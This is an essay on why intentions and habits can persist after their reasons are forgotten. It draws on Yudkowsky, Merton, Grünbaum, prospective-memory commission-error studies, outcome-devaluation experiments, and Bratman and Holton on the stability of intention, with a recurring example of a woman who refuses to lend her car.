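Yudkowsky's main real-world example is American schooling under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that required schools to test their pupils. He cites a study in the San Francisco Bay Area in which 80 per cent of elementary-school teachers reported spending less than an hour a week on science, and 16 per cent reported spending none. He blames the time spent preparing for tests, but he bases this only on what he has heard, so the figures are more an illustration of his argument than evidence for it.

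Each link between an action and its result, Yudkowsky writes, loses both information and incentive. Only the loss of information resembles forgetting. A teacher who drops science to prepare a class for a test knows what school is for, and so do the officials who set the test. Reminding them would change little, because they answer to people who look at the scores. A pupil who learns sword-fighting from someone else may really not know why he should parry at a given moment, and so may not recognise when parrying is a mistake. He would benefit from an explanation. (AI agents that hand work to one another can also pass on a goal that has already drifted.)

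The American sociologist Robert Merton described a different process in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy and personality. An organisation needs reliable staff, so it trains them to be devoted to its rules. Officials then come to treat the rules as absolute, stop thinking about their purpose, and apply them in circumstances that the people who wrote the rules never foresaw. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

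His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who in 1927 declared his intention to become an American citizen and then flew for Admiral Byrd's expedition to Antarctica. The Department of Labor ruled that he could not have his citizenship papers because the voyage had interrupted the five years of continuous residence he needed. The expedition was American, and Americans had a claim to the region he was in.

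Yudkowsky's door-opener would stop as soon as the payments did, but Merton's officials have come to care about the rule itself, as Mill's miser cares about money. The Balchen ruling doesn't prove they did, though. An official could have known what the residence rule was for, thought the outcome silly, and still believed he had no authority to make an exception. A better test would have been to give the officials that authority and see whether they used it.

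### Long plans in a single mind

Yudkowsky also has a theoretical reason to expect single minds to keep track of their purposes. In decision theory, a means has value only through what it is likely to bring about. If chocolate is all the driver wants, the value of opening the car door is the probability that it will get her chocolate, multiplied by the value of the chocolate. When the probability falls to zero, so does the value of opening the door. This describes an agent who recalculates the value of each step. Someone with an internalised intention doesn't do that, and so can go on valuing a step that can no longer achieve its purpose.

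The trip to the supermarket is also an easy case. It takes perhaps half an hour, the driver can keep the whole plan in mind, and she can see at once from the empty shelf that it has failed. Mara's plan has lasted for years, and she can't see its results because of her refusals. She is now in roughly the position of the sword-fighting pupil, with her younger self as the teacher, because she has the rule but not the explanation.

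She still has advantages over an organisation. She suffers from her own mistakes, so she has an incentive to avoid them even though she has forgotten the reason, and she may recover it from her sister or an old letter. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people lose their own purposes less often than organisations do. But people will probably lose them more often the longer a plan runs and the less they see of its results.

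Yudkowsky rarely notices such cases, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. Anyone would notice a person opening and slamming a car door for no reason, but a woman who won't lend her car just seems to prefer not to. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking people to write down their reasons when they adopt personal rules, then asking them for those reasons again ten years later.

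## How does memory keep an intention going, and does it let go when the task is done?

Mara decided only once, after the crash, so something in her memory must connect that decision with what she tells the neighbour years later. Remembering that she decided would not be enough, because a person can remember deciding to do something and still have to decide whether to do it.

### Remembering a decision and being committed

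In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, the philosopher Thor Grünbaum describes a man who stops for lunch while assembling IKEA furniture and carries on afterwards. He doesn't reconsider whether to build it, yet finishing it is as much his own rational action as starting it was. Grünbaum infers that the man has kept both his commitment to the task and a representation of it. With only the representation, he would know what he had been building but would still have to decide whether to go on.

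On Grünbaum's view, a person who remembers a commitment is committed again, without representing the commitment. This differs from remembering a holiday, which involves representing a past event, and from remembering that Paris is in France, which involves representing a fact.

Grünbaum illustrates life without this kind of memory with Leonard Shelby, the main character of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and relies on notes to himself. If he found a note that read "Find him and kill him", he would have to work out who "him" is and whether the note records something he intends to do, something he has already done, or an order meant for someone else.

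Grünbaum then imagines moving the notes inside Shelby's head. This "internalist Shelby" can recall past events and facts, including what he once decided, but he has no separate memory for commitments. Each recollection still reaches him as a message from his past self, and he has to consider what it means before he decides what to do. People who kept reopening their decisions like this could not rely on their own plans. Since people do rely on them, Grünbaum concludes, they must retain commitments in some other form than messages. (AI agents that resume a long task from a written summary are in something like Shelby's position.)

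Acting on a message can be quick. A woman who reads "2 pm, dentist" in her diary doesn't weigh up the case for dental care before she sets off. Similarly, Shelby need not go through his original reasons again, only work out what the note means and decide to comply. He would get things done, but each time he read a note he might decide otherwise. He could adopt a policy of always following his notes, but the policy would itself be a commitment, and if he stored it as another note, he would have to decide whether to obey that note too.

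Grünbaum's own proposal is the state-transition account, in which a commitment is usually a standing state in long-term memory. When the right occasion arises, it becomes occurrent in working memory, the small, short-lived store that people use for what they are currently doing. It is the same commitment throughout, so the person has nothing to decide. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, similarly holds that an intention for the future becomes an intention in action when the time comes, and then changes shape as the person completes more of the action.

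This transition can happen without the rationale. If Mara's memory gave her only the message "I decided not to lend the car", she would have cause to ask why, and on finding no answer she might hand over the keys. On the state-transition account the neighbour's request makes her actively committed straight away, and she never reaches a point where she needs the reason. That explains how her refusal can outlive her memory of the insurance. It also means that what saves her from endless reconsideration deprives her of an occasion to notice that the reason is missing. (Whether it is rational for her to carry on is a separate matter.)

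*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) suggests how the reason might be lost. It argues that stored intentions change while nobody is thinking about them, and gives the example of a woman who settled on a career months ago. She never reconsiders and gets no decisive news, but when the plan next comes up it motivates her less, because past disappointments now stand out more. Three processes could cause such changes. The brain replays experiences and revises the value attached to them, memories take on a different emotional tone, and they become more abstract as they lose the detail of particular occasions. These changes can alter the intention itself or only what surrounds it, including the reasons for it. Mara could have lost the details of particular occasions, such as the crash, the bill and the phone call to her insurer, while "I don't lend the car" stayed intact. This history is plausible, but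 the paper infers how memory probably treats intentions from how memory behaves in general.

### The forgotten corkscrew

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a different kind of loss. Al is sweeping his kitchen floor when he notices a corkscrew on the counter, and he intends to put it in its drawer when he finishes. By the time he has put the broom away, he has forgotten what he meant to do. He still knows that he meant to do something now, in the kitchen. He looks around, tries to think, and remembers within a minute or so, without having seen the corkscrew. He then puts it away. Mele asks whether Al had a single intention that persisted the whole time.

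Arguably, Al did not intend to put the corkscrew away during the minute when he couldn't remember it. Intentions help people plan, and his was no help then. If a friend had suggested going straight out, he could not have said what he would be leaving undone. But when he remembers the corkscrew, he just goes and puts it away, without treating the memory as news about his past and deciding what to do about it. On Grünbaum's account, a standing commitment behaves this way when it becomes active, so the commitment must have been in his memory all along. This seems the better answer, provided we accept that an intention can persist for a while without being able to help him plan.

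Al notices right away that he has forgotten what he intended to do, because he can't act until he remembers. Mara, however, can refuse people for years without needing to remember her reason.

Wayne Wu, in *Movements of the Mind. Post 3*, goes further than Grünbaum and holds that intention is itself a type of memory, a "memory for work". He imagines an evil neuroscientist who disrupts a person's brain so that she loses her intention just as someone asks her why she is doing something. She could only answer, "Um, what am I doing?" Wu takes this to show that an intention keeps a person's plan available to her while she acts.

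Wu also describes how an intention becomes more specific during action. A person first intends to act on things of a certain type, then perceives one of them, and so intends to act on that one. Mara intends to refuse anyone who asks for her car, hears the neighbour ask, and so intends to refuse him. None of these steps involves her reason for refusing, which is her insurance. If a neuroscientist removed only that reason, she could still say what she was doing and keep doing it.

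Wu links intention to working memory, which fits cases where a person is acting or about to act. Mara's rule has lasted for years, far longer than working memory can hold anything, so it also needs the long-term storage that Grünbaum describes.

### A race between intentions

People usually have several intentions stored at once, and the right one has to come to mind at the right time. *A computational theory of intention selection* points out that earlier theories and the standard experiments dealt with one intention at a time, so they did not explain how a person comes to act on one of several.

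In 2021 Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk published a mathematical model in which the intentions in long-term memory race one another, and the winner enters working memory. The Conversation's *Why it isn't always your fault when you can't remember* explains that an intention's speed depends on how well it matches the person's surroundings and how important it is to her, meaning how rewarding it would be to carry out. For example, an intention to take a yellow pill straight after the last bite of dinner can match her surroundings better than an intention to take her medicine. Chance also affects which intention wins.

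A simple race of this kind shows how much chance can matter. Each intention has a rate, and at every moment its chance of finishing is proportional to that rate. The probability that it finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If phoning a friend has a rate of 6, walking the dog 3 and buying fruit 1, the phone call finishes first six times in ten. If the call becomes twice as important and its rate doubles to 12, it finishes first 12 times in 16, which means another intention still beats it in one race out of four.

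Mara's rule should do well in such a race because "Could I borrow your car?" matches it almost perfectly. Her reason could affect the race only through how important the rule feels to her, so if it still feels important after she has forgotten the reason, the rule will keep winning.

Forgetting an intention altogether seems fairly uncommon. The Conversation puts the probability at 3 to 10 per cent. According to UniDistance's *Exploring the interplay of daily demands and future intentions*, memory failure accounts for only about 10 to 14 per cent of unfulfilled everyday intentions. Changed priorities, lack of time and low motivation account for the rest.

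### Long projects and immediate choices

Grünbaum assumes that a decision about the future can control what a person does when the time comes. Some researchers think people can manage long projects without such decisions. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes a model of agency based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. The agent learns to predict the total future reward that will follow from each action, called the action's value, and chooses by comparing these values.

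On this view, a long project is a series of immediate choices. A student finishes a thesis because working on it seems like the best thing to do on each of several hundred mornings, and the choices are consistent because the values stay fairly stable. Memory supplies facts and past experiences that help the agent predict rewards, but it does not have to store any commitment.

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 paper, argues against this view. It considers someone who must do an unpleasant task before Friday. She can put it off each day, but the longer she waits, the more likely something will stop her from doing it. Psychological studies show that people can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

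An example with invented numbers shows why that is hard to explain. Suppose the task is filling in a form, and having it done is worth 30 to her. The tedium counts for 10 if she faces it today but only 6 if it is still in the future, and each day's delay carries a 5 per cent risk that she never does it. On Sunday, filling it in on Monday looks best, at 30 − 6 = 24, against 0.95 × 24 = 22.8 for Tuesday. But on Monday morning the tedium counts for 10, so doing the form now is worth only 30 − 10 = 20, while leaving it until Tuesday is still worth 22.8. She will put it off until Thursday if she chooses afresh each day, but will do it on Monday if she decided on Sunday and doesn't reopen the question.

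The paper examines three replies a reinforcement-learning theorist could make, and rejects them all. One is that people's actions reveal their true preferences, so if someone fills in a form on Monday, it can't have been so unpleasant compared with her other options. This reply is flawed because it fits whatever she does, and because it doesn't distinguish someone who doesn't mind forms from someone who dreads them but fills them in anyway.

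Another reply is that she accounts for the growing risk by adopting a higher-level policy of acting early. If the daily risk were 20 per cent, she would not need the policy, because waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 24 = 19.2. At 5 per cent she does need it, and a policy she follows even when waiting has the higher value at that moment is hard to distinguish from an intention. The remaining reply is that she simulates doing the task in advance, which links its steps into a single unit. That might explain how she completes the form once she has begun, but it is less clear why she would begin on Monday.

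If Mara weighed the pros and cons each time someone asked to borrow her car, she would take the new insurance into account, whether or not she remembered why she used to refuse. If people in her position keep refusing, something else is guiding them, whether an old intention or a habit.

*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two views. In its account, the brain keeps updating values, but a standing intention filters out conflicting options before the person evaluates them. A filter based purely on value could not do this, because a conflicting option might be one the person would value highly. She deliberates again only when some signal, such as a conflict or a large enough shift in value, crosses a threshold. If Mara has such a filter, she never considers what lending the car would be like, so it makes no difference to her that lending has become safe.

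### When the task is finished

Shelby could not tell from his note whether he had already done what it described. People with ordinary memories sometimes have similar trouble. Someone who has already taken her evening pill may see the bottle and take another. Psychologists call it a commission error when a person carries out an intention that she has already completed or that has been cancelled.

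In *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (2020), Möschl, Fischer and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of prospective memory, which is memory for things one means to do later. In one design, participants work at a continuous task, such as judging whether strings of letters are words. During an active phase, they must also do something extra, such as pressing a particular key, whenever a certain cue appears. The experimenter then tells them that the extra task is over. In the finished phase, the cue appears again while they continue judging words. Researchers record whether participants still press the key, which is called a commission error, and whether the old cue slows them down.

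Scullin and Bugg, in *Failing to Forget*, tested 103 students. They told 70 of them to press Q if they saw either of two words, such as "fish" and "writer", on a coloured background. The other 33, the control group, were never told about the Q key. Participants kept their non-dominant hand in their lap so that a resting finger couldn't press Q by accident. After the active phase, the 70 read that the Q task was finished. They then saw 260 more strings of letters, in which one of the old cues appeared once, either early (for 34 students) or near the end (for 36).

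About a quarter of the 70 students pressed Q. The rate was 29 per cent when the cue came early and 22 per cent when it came late, but the difference was not reliable. Yet 94.3 per cent said afterwards that they had believed the task was over, and the results were the same when Scullin and Bugg excluded anyone who had expressed doubt. The students also did not seem to be watching for the cue. Just before the early cue appeared, they were judging words about as fast as the control group, whereas they had been slower in the active phase. One student reported pressing Q automatically while part of their mind objected. Another wrote "better safe than sorry", which sounds more like a choice.

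Möschl and colleagues describe two accounts of what happens to a finished intention. On the inhibition account, people actively reduce its activation in memory once they have carried it out, perhaps to make room for new intentions. The evidence for this comes mostly from studies in which participants memorise two short scripts, such as setting a table and clearing a desk, and perform one of them. Several of these studies found that participants were then slower to recognise words from the script they had performed than words from the other one. On the retrieval account, the old cue keeps bringing the intention to mind. Commission errors support this account, as does the finding that old cues slow people down more than equally striking cues that were never linked to a task.

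The two accounts can explain some of the same results. Slow recognition of a word might mean that the memory is suppressed, or that it has come back and is interfering. Möschl and colleagues suggest that deactivation is a matter of degree, and that people might suppress the general meaning of a finished task quickly while the link between cue and action fades more slowly. Either way, the commission errors make it very unlikely that people switch off a finished intention immediately and completely.

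Commission errors are more likely when the cue is striking and strongly linked to the action, when the person is doing the same continuous task as before, or when her attention is divided. Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012), in *Whoops, I Did It Again*, found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to repeat a finished action, although the two groups had done about equally well while the task was active. A common explanation is that the cue brings the intention back and the person then fails to stop herself, and stopping would be harder for anyone with weaker executive control. Fatigue may also make these errors more likely. In Scullin and Bugg's experiment, the students who erred on the late cue had become much slower by then, but there was no independent measure of tiredness.

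A more recent paper, *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, by Marcel Kurtz and colleagues, tracked participants' mouse movements just after the cue appeared. According to TU Dresden's *New study on prospective memory* (2022), participants first reactivated the finished intention by reflex, and a slower memory process followed. The slower process could be a check on whether the intention still applies, which would fit the student who pressed Q while part of their mind objected.

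People also make more of these errors with an intention that they never had the chance to carry out. In *The role of cue salience in prospective memory commission errors* (Mello, Matos and Albuquerque, 2024), participants formed an intention, met no cue, and then learned that they did not need to act on it. One explanation is that the memory of having done the action works as a "stop tag" on the old cue.

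This evidence is only a limited guide to Mara's case. Most of the studies in the 2020 review had between 9 and 40 participants per condition or study, so their estimates of the risk are imprecise, and some found no commission errors at all. The laboratory studies that followed finished intentions did so for only about 3 to 10 minutes, and nobody knows how often people make such errors in daily life. The participants also still knew why they had acted. They had pressed Q because the experimenter asked them to, and minutes later they could remember both that request and the instruction to stop. The experiments therefore show that an action can persist even when a person knows the reason for it has gone, but not what happens when she has forgotten the reason.

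Mara's rule also has no last step, unlike a task such as pressing Q. She can refuse a hundred people without completing it, so she never forms a memory of having finished. In the laboratory, people get better at ignoring an old cue as they meet it again and respond to it in a new way, but Mara gives every borrower the same answer, and nobody has told her that the task is over.

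## When does a repeated intention become a habit that ignores its goal?

By her hundredth refusal, Mara may be saying no out of habit rather than carrying out an intention. Many psychologists define a habit as an action that a familiar cue triggers whether or not the person still wants its result. The standard test for this is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters train an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action continues.

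### Rats that went on pressing

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pressing in order to eat, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing. To find out which, the experimenter lets the rat gorge on pellets, or pairs them with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and then returns the rat to the lever. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, making the pellets less desirable should directly reduce pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces pellets and takes account of how much it now wants them.

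The lever delivers no food during the test, because a rat that pressed and tasted the pellets it now dislikes could learn from that to stop pressing. Rats also press less when food stops coming, so experimenters compare rats whose reward has lost its value with rats whose reward has not.

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test around 1980. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes an experiment that Adams published in 1982. Every press earned food, and some rats earned 100 rewards while others earned 500. Adams then made half of each group ill by giving them lithium chloride after they had eaten the food, and gave the rest harmless saline. In the unrewarded test, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed much less if they had been made ill. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often whether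 or not they had been made ill. When pressing earned food again, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others in both groups. So the heavily trained rats had learned to dislike the food, but their dislike had not affected their pressing in the unrewarded test.

Factors other than repetition also led rats to ignore devaluation. Adams gave some rats hundreds of free rewards with the lever withdrawn, and they too kept pressing after devaluation, although they had earned only 100 rewards by pressing. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared two ways of rewarding rats. Some rats earned more food by pressing faster, while others gained little by it because food became available only after a certain time. After the same number of rewards, only the rats on the timed schedule ignored devaluation.

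Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to perform several actions and found that even a heavily practised one stayed sensitive to the reward's value. Dickinson and colleagues replied that a rat performing several actions keeps noticing the connection between each action and its result. If so, Mara, who always gives the same answer, may well have formed a habit.

The rats may still have known what the lever was for. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated a small region at the front of the brain in heavily trained rats, their pressing became sensitive to the food's value again. Nelson concludes that the knowledge had survived but something had suppressed its influence. The rats are therefore more like a car owner who remembers the whole story and refuses anyway than like Mara, who can't say why she refuses.

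### A stored value and its missing reason

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a computational explanation. An agent can plan, by working out what each action will lead to and how good that would be now, or it can store a number for each action that keeps a running summary of how well the action has turned out. Looking up the number is quick, but the number reflects only how good the results were, not what they were.

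Suppose pressing a lever has a stored value of 10, and the food has just become worth 0. A planner reasons that pressing leads to food and food is worth nothing, so the value of pressing drops to 0 at once. The other kind of learner must press and be disappointed. After each trial it moves the stored value part of the way towards what it received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

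With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining value. A value of 10 falls to 9 after one trial, about 4.8 after seven and 1.09 after 21. It takes 22 trials to fall below 1.

The unrewarded test separates the two kinds of agent because an empty food tray counts as a reward of 0 for both the rats that dislike the food and the rats that still want it. Stored values therefore fall at the same rate in both groups, so any difference in how much they press must come from knowing what pressing leads to.

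Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Stored values guide choices poorly after a few trials but well after hundreds, which would explain why habits take over with practice.

Mara's position is worse than the rat's. Say that lending her car has a stored value of −10 because of the crash, and that the new policy has made it worth 0. She would need 22 uneventful loans to bring the value above −1, and she never makes one. Her insurer's letter can't help either, since the number contains nothing about insurance. (Developers also train AI systems by reward, and a goal learned that way may come without its reason too.)

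The theory explains the rats' behavior well, but the human evidence supports only half of it. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that estimated how much people relied on planning and on stored values, then gave them a devaluation test. People who planned more adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. Relying more on stored values made no difference, although the theory implies that it should make people persist.

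### Can experimenters give people habits?

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have reproduced the rat result in people, though with only 31 participants. The participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

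In five experiments between 2011 and 2016, De Wit and colleagues failed to induce habits by extra training. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the equipment. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. The extra practice made no reliable difference. A second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. In a third, 43 people earned different coins by pressing keys, and a fictional stock-market crash then made some of the coins worthless.

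The last two experiments repeated the snack study, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100, yet both cut back on the snack they had tired of. The data from the last three experiments were roughly four times as probable if longer training had no effect on people's response to devaluation as if it had one. The two avoidance experiments were less conclusive.

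Pool and colleagues, working across several laboratories, and Gera and colleagues, using a brain scanner, made larger attempts and also found no effect of extra training. But in both studies, most participants kept pressing for the snack they had supposedly had enough of, even after a single day of training. Both teams inferred that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days add nothing.

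Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of those people still wanted the snack. They might have planned to eat it later, or stopped eating early out of embarrassment. To rule this out, the researchers paid 107 students for collecting pictures of gold bars and diamonds, then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. Most students clearly cut back on that one (31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three). Habit-like behaviour was less common after more training, which is hard to explain if everyone had formed a habit on the first day.

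Students who still rated the costly item relatively highly were more likely to keep pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same tendency when they reanalysed the two earlier data sets. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so still wanting the item probably explains only part of why students kept pressing.

Other methods have had similar trouble. In one alternative test, acting prevents the reward instead of producing it. Heavily trained rats keep pressing anyway, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, could not detect new habits in people this way. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people report acting more automatically but did not make them more likely to respond habitually.

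Experimenters have had more success detecting habits when they hurry people. Hardwick and colleagues taught participants four responses, in one session or over four days, and then changed two of them. The group trained for four days gave the old responses more often, but only when they had very little time to prepare. This suggests that practice does build habits in people, but that they can usually override them if they have a moment to think.

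A few days in a laboratory may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict what they ate in a meeting room.

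### Is a habitual action intentional?

Dickinson treats habits as the opposite of purposive action, because a stimulus triggers them. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle similarly held that actions done purely from habit are not done on purpose. Echarte (2014), in *Teleological markers*, contrasts Dickinson's view with Daniel Dennett's view that automatic behaviour can still be voluntary. People shape many of their automatic responses in advance, much as a man sets an alarm clock before he goes to sleep, and those responses remain theirs even if they no longer remember the goal. But it is difficult to know that there was a goal, because, as Echarte notes, people can also invent one afterwards for a movement that never had any.

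Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, argues that habitual action is automatic, since it involves no deliberation or trying, but that people are responsible for it because it stays under their control. That seems right for the person eating stale popcorn, who could stop once they noticed the taste.

Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, argues more boldly that people can act intentionally from habit without seeing anything good about what they are doing. He imagines Chris, who arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds almost everyone naked. Chris isn't embarrassed about his body and sees no advantage in staying covered, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. He knows what he is doing and has chosen to do it, so it would be odd to deny that he does it intentionally.

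Joseph Raz would deny that Chris was acting intentionally if Chris really saw no value in keeping them on, because Raz thinks agents approve of their intentional actions in some respect. Raz's defenders could say that Chris is saving himself the effort of deciding, or protecting a habit that is useful elsewhere. Owens replies that if Chris acted for the sake of those benefits, he would be weighing up the case and not acting from habit. Benefits that Chris didn't know about wouldn't make sense of his action either. A man who craves sawdust might have a vitamin deficiency that sawdust relieves, but that wouldn't make sense of his eating it.

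Owens argues that Chris differs from the man eating sawdust because Chris formed his habit by repeatedly choosing to wear trunks, originally for reasons, and because he would not let the habit decide what he wears if he thought the habit itself had no value. Nail-biting fails the first condition because the nail-biter never chose to start, though she might stop on learning that it disgusts others.

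The case against Raz is persuasive only if "I don't go naked in public" isn't itself Chris's reason. David Velleman, whom Owens cites, calls anything that makes an action intelligible a reason for it, even if the agent sees nothing desirable in the action. On that usage Chris does have a reason, and Owens and Velleman differ only over the word "reason". Both still disagree with Raz, who requires the agent to see some good in what he does. Owens's dispute with Ryle is also narrower than it looks, because Owens sets aside automatic routines, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue. He finds a precedent for his own use of "habit" in Mill's remarks on habits of willing. A student who presses a key before she can stop herself hasn't made the kind of choice Chris makes.

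Owens also distinguishes habits from policies, which are general intentions. Someone might adopt a policy of running every morning because he thinks it will add five years to his life. If he learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, carrying on as a matter of policy no longer makes sense. A habit may have no single reason behind it. Someone might walk on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday to get away from his work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has a habit of walking, which isn't undermined if any of those reasons lapses.

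Mara's rule began as a policy with one rationale, so on this account it no longer makes her refusals intelligible once her sister explains about the insurance. By then, though, she may also have a habit. Her next refusal could still be intelligible if she sees something good in being a person who keeps her things to herself.

### Dewey on habit as will

The American philosopher John Dewey would object to the idea that a separate judgement keeps habit in check. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argues that habits together make up the self, because they push people into action and shape what they want without waiting, as tools do, for a decision to use them. He thinks bad habits show this most clearly. In his view, a gambler's habit defeats his resolutions because it is part of him, and the gambler calls it an outside force only to spare his pride.

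Dewey's main example is a man with bad posture who tells himself to stand up straight. He braces himself and ends up standing badly in a different way. He has never stood properly, so he doesn't know what it feels like, and even his idea of the goal comes from his bad habit. He needs to stop thinking about posture and find some other act that prevents the old slouch and leads towards better posture.

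Dewey's view is a problem for Owens, because Owens relies on people's judgement of a habit's value to keep it under their control, and Dewey thinks existing habits form that judgement. After years of refusing her neighbour's requests, Mara may admire self-reliance partly because she has practised it. Dewey probably overstates the point, since people do come to condemn lifelong habits, as many smokers have. But he is right that condemning a habit seldom ends it. If Mara wanted to change, she might do better to offer her neighbour the car before he asks than to resolve to say yes next time.

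### Habits and internalised intentions

An internalised intention can look just like a habit. In both cases Mara refuses at once, without working out why. The devaluation test cannot distinguish them either, because a self-sustaining intention would also persist after she learned that refusing no longer protects her.

Unlike a habit of refusing to lend the car, an intention not to lend it affects a person's other plans even when nobody is asking for it. If Mara has the intention and her brother is coming to stay for a week, she will look up bus times for him or suggest that he hire a car. If she has only the habit, she may tell him that he'll have no trouble getting around, and then find herself saying no when he asks for the keys. Chris could have either an intention to stay covered or a habit of doing so. If he reads beforehand that the beach is a nudist one, the intention gives him a reason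 to choose another beach, but a habit that only the sight of the beach sets off does not.

A person's intentions are supposed to be consistent with one another, but habits also don't have to be consistent with intentions. A man can intend to give up sugar and still have a habit of putting two spoonfuls in his tea. He isn't being irrational in having both, though he will need to pay attention when he makes tea to avoid adding the sugar.

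People can usually avow their intentions too. Mara says "I don't lend my car" to state where she stands, and she would correct a friend who promised it to someone on her behalf. A person with a mere habit might report it with surprise, as something she has noticed about herself. Avowal is a less reliable sign than planning, because Mara could sincerely deny an intention she has. If she denies having any rule but still looks up buses for her brother, her planning is better evidence of her intention than her denial.

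## Is it rational to carry out an intention whose reasons are forgotten?

Suppose Mara turns the neighbour down because she still intends not to lend her car, and not merely out of habit. A critic could say that she should lend it unless she can find a reason not to. Several philosophers would partly defend her, mostly because people who reconsidered every decision before acting on it would get little done. Their arguments apply much better to some forgotten reasons than to others.

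### Why limited agents leave decisions alone

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that people need their intentions to be somewhat stable, or resistant to reconsideration, because deliberation takes time and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later plans. He contrasts them with "frictionless deliberators", imaginary agents who can instantly work out the best thing to do. Such an agent would need no standing intention about lending its car, because it could assess each borrower from scratch.

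Donald Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report", which a person has no general reason to act on if her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison neglects the stability of intentions. Suppose a woman has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she would still choose the theatre, she gains nothing by reconsidering. Even if she would change her mind, she might have to find out about concert tickets, work out how to get there and rearrange her evening. She should reconsider only if the benefit of switching would outweigh the trouble of reconsidering. So she can reasonably see a play that she wouldn't have chosen if she had decided afresh at the door.

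People seldom decide explicitly whether to reconsider an intention. They rely on what Bratman calls habits of reconsideration, which lead them to stop and think in response to some news and ignore the rest. He judges these habits by their long-run results. If Mara's habits serve her well enough overall, it is reasonable for her not to reopen a question today, even if reopening it today would have been better. Bratman holds that it is reasonable for her to act on an intention if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable since then not to reconsider it, and he does not also require her to remember her reasons.

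But habits of reconsideration work well only if a person can recognise news that bears on their reasons, and Mara no longer can. The same reluctance to reopen questions may therefore work well when she remembers her reasons but less well when she has forgotten them, so a fair test of her habits would assess the two cases separately.

Bratman also restricts his defence to people who don't stop to think. He wants to avoid a fault similar to what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a generally useful rule even when one can see that breaking it would do more good. Once Mara's sister has explained the new policy and Mara has thought it over, she can't justify refusing by saying that it's usually better not to think. Bratman attributes a less restricted view to Edward McClennen and rejects it for people, though he conjectures that it may suit the design of an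 artificial planner.

### Resolutions against temptation

Richard Holton gives a similar argument in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). Information is scarce and reasoning takes effort, so people need some way to store a decision and act on it later without repeating the reasoning. He is especially interested in resolutions, which people make because they expect to be tempted. Temptation often changes what a person thinks best, as well as what she wants. Someone who has quit smoking may sincerely conclude at a party that one cigarette would be fine.

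According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton thinks a resolution prevents people from giving in to temptation because it consists of two intentions, a first-order one, such as not to smoke, and a second-order one to keep to the first. The paper objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the related problem that further reasons for holding firm may not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in very vivid.

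Forgetting makes this worse. If the smoker has forgotten her doctor's warning but not the taste of a cigarette, she will find reasons to smoke and none against it. That gives her a good reason not to reconsider her decision at a party. Mara isn't tempted in the same way, but her view is just as one-sided. On the doorstep she can see that her neighbour needs a car, but she can't remember what her refusal is supposed to protect.

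*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that a resolute person can treat her past judgement as one side of a disagreement. This idea suits forgotten reasons well, because a sensible colleague's disagreement gives you some cause to doubt your own view even before she explains hers. Similarly, Mara can give weight to having once ruled out lending the car, even though she can't recall her argument. But she needs to remember that the decision was hers, because if the rule might have come from her father, she doesn't know whose judgement she would be overruling.

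### Can the intention itself be a reason?

Mara might offer a simpler defence, that her resolution not to lend the car is itself a reason not to lend it. Most philosophers of action reject this as bootstrapping. If intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, she could create a reason for almost anything just by deciding to do it. John Broome uses the example of someone wondering whether to visit Paris. The reasons are slightly against going, but she weighs them badly and decides to go. If her decision counted as a further reason, it could shift the balance in favour of going and make her mistaken choice correct.

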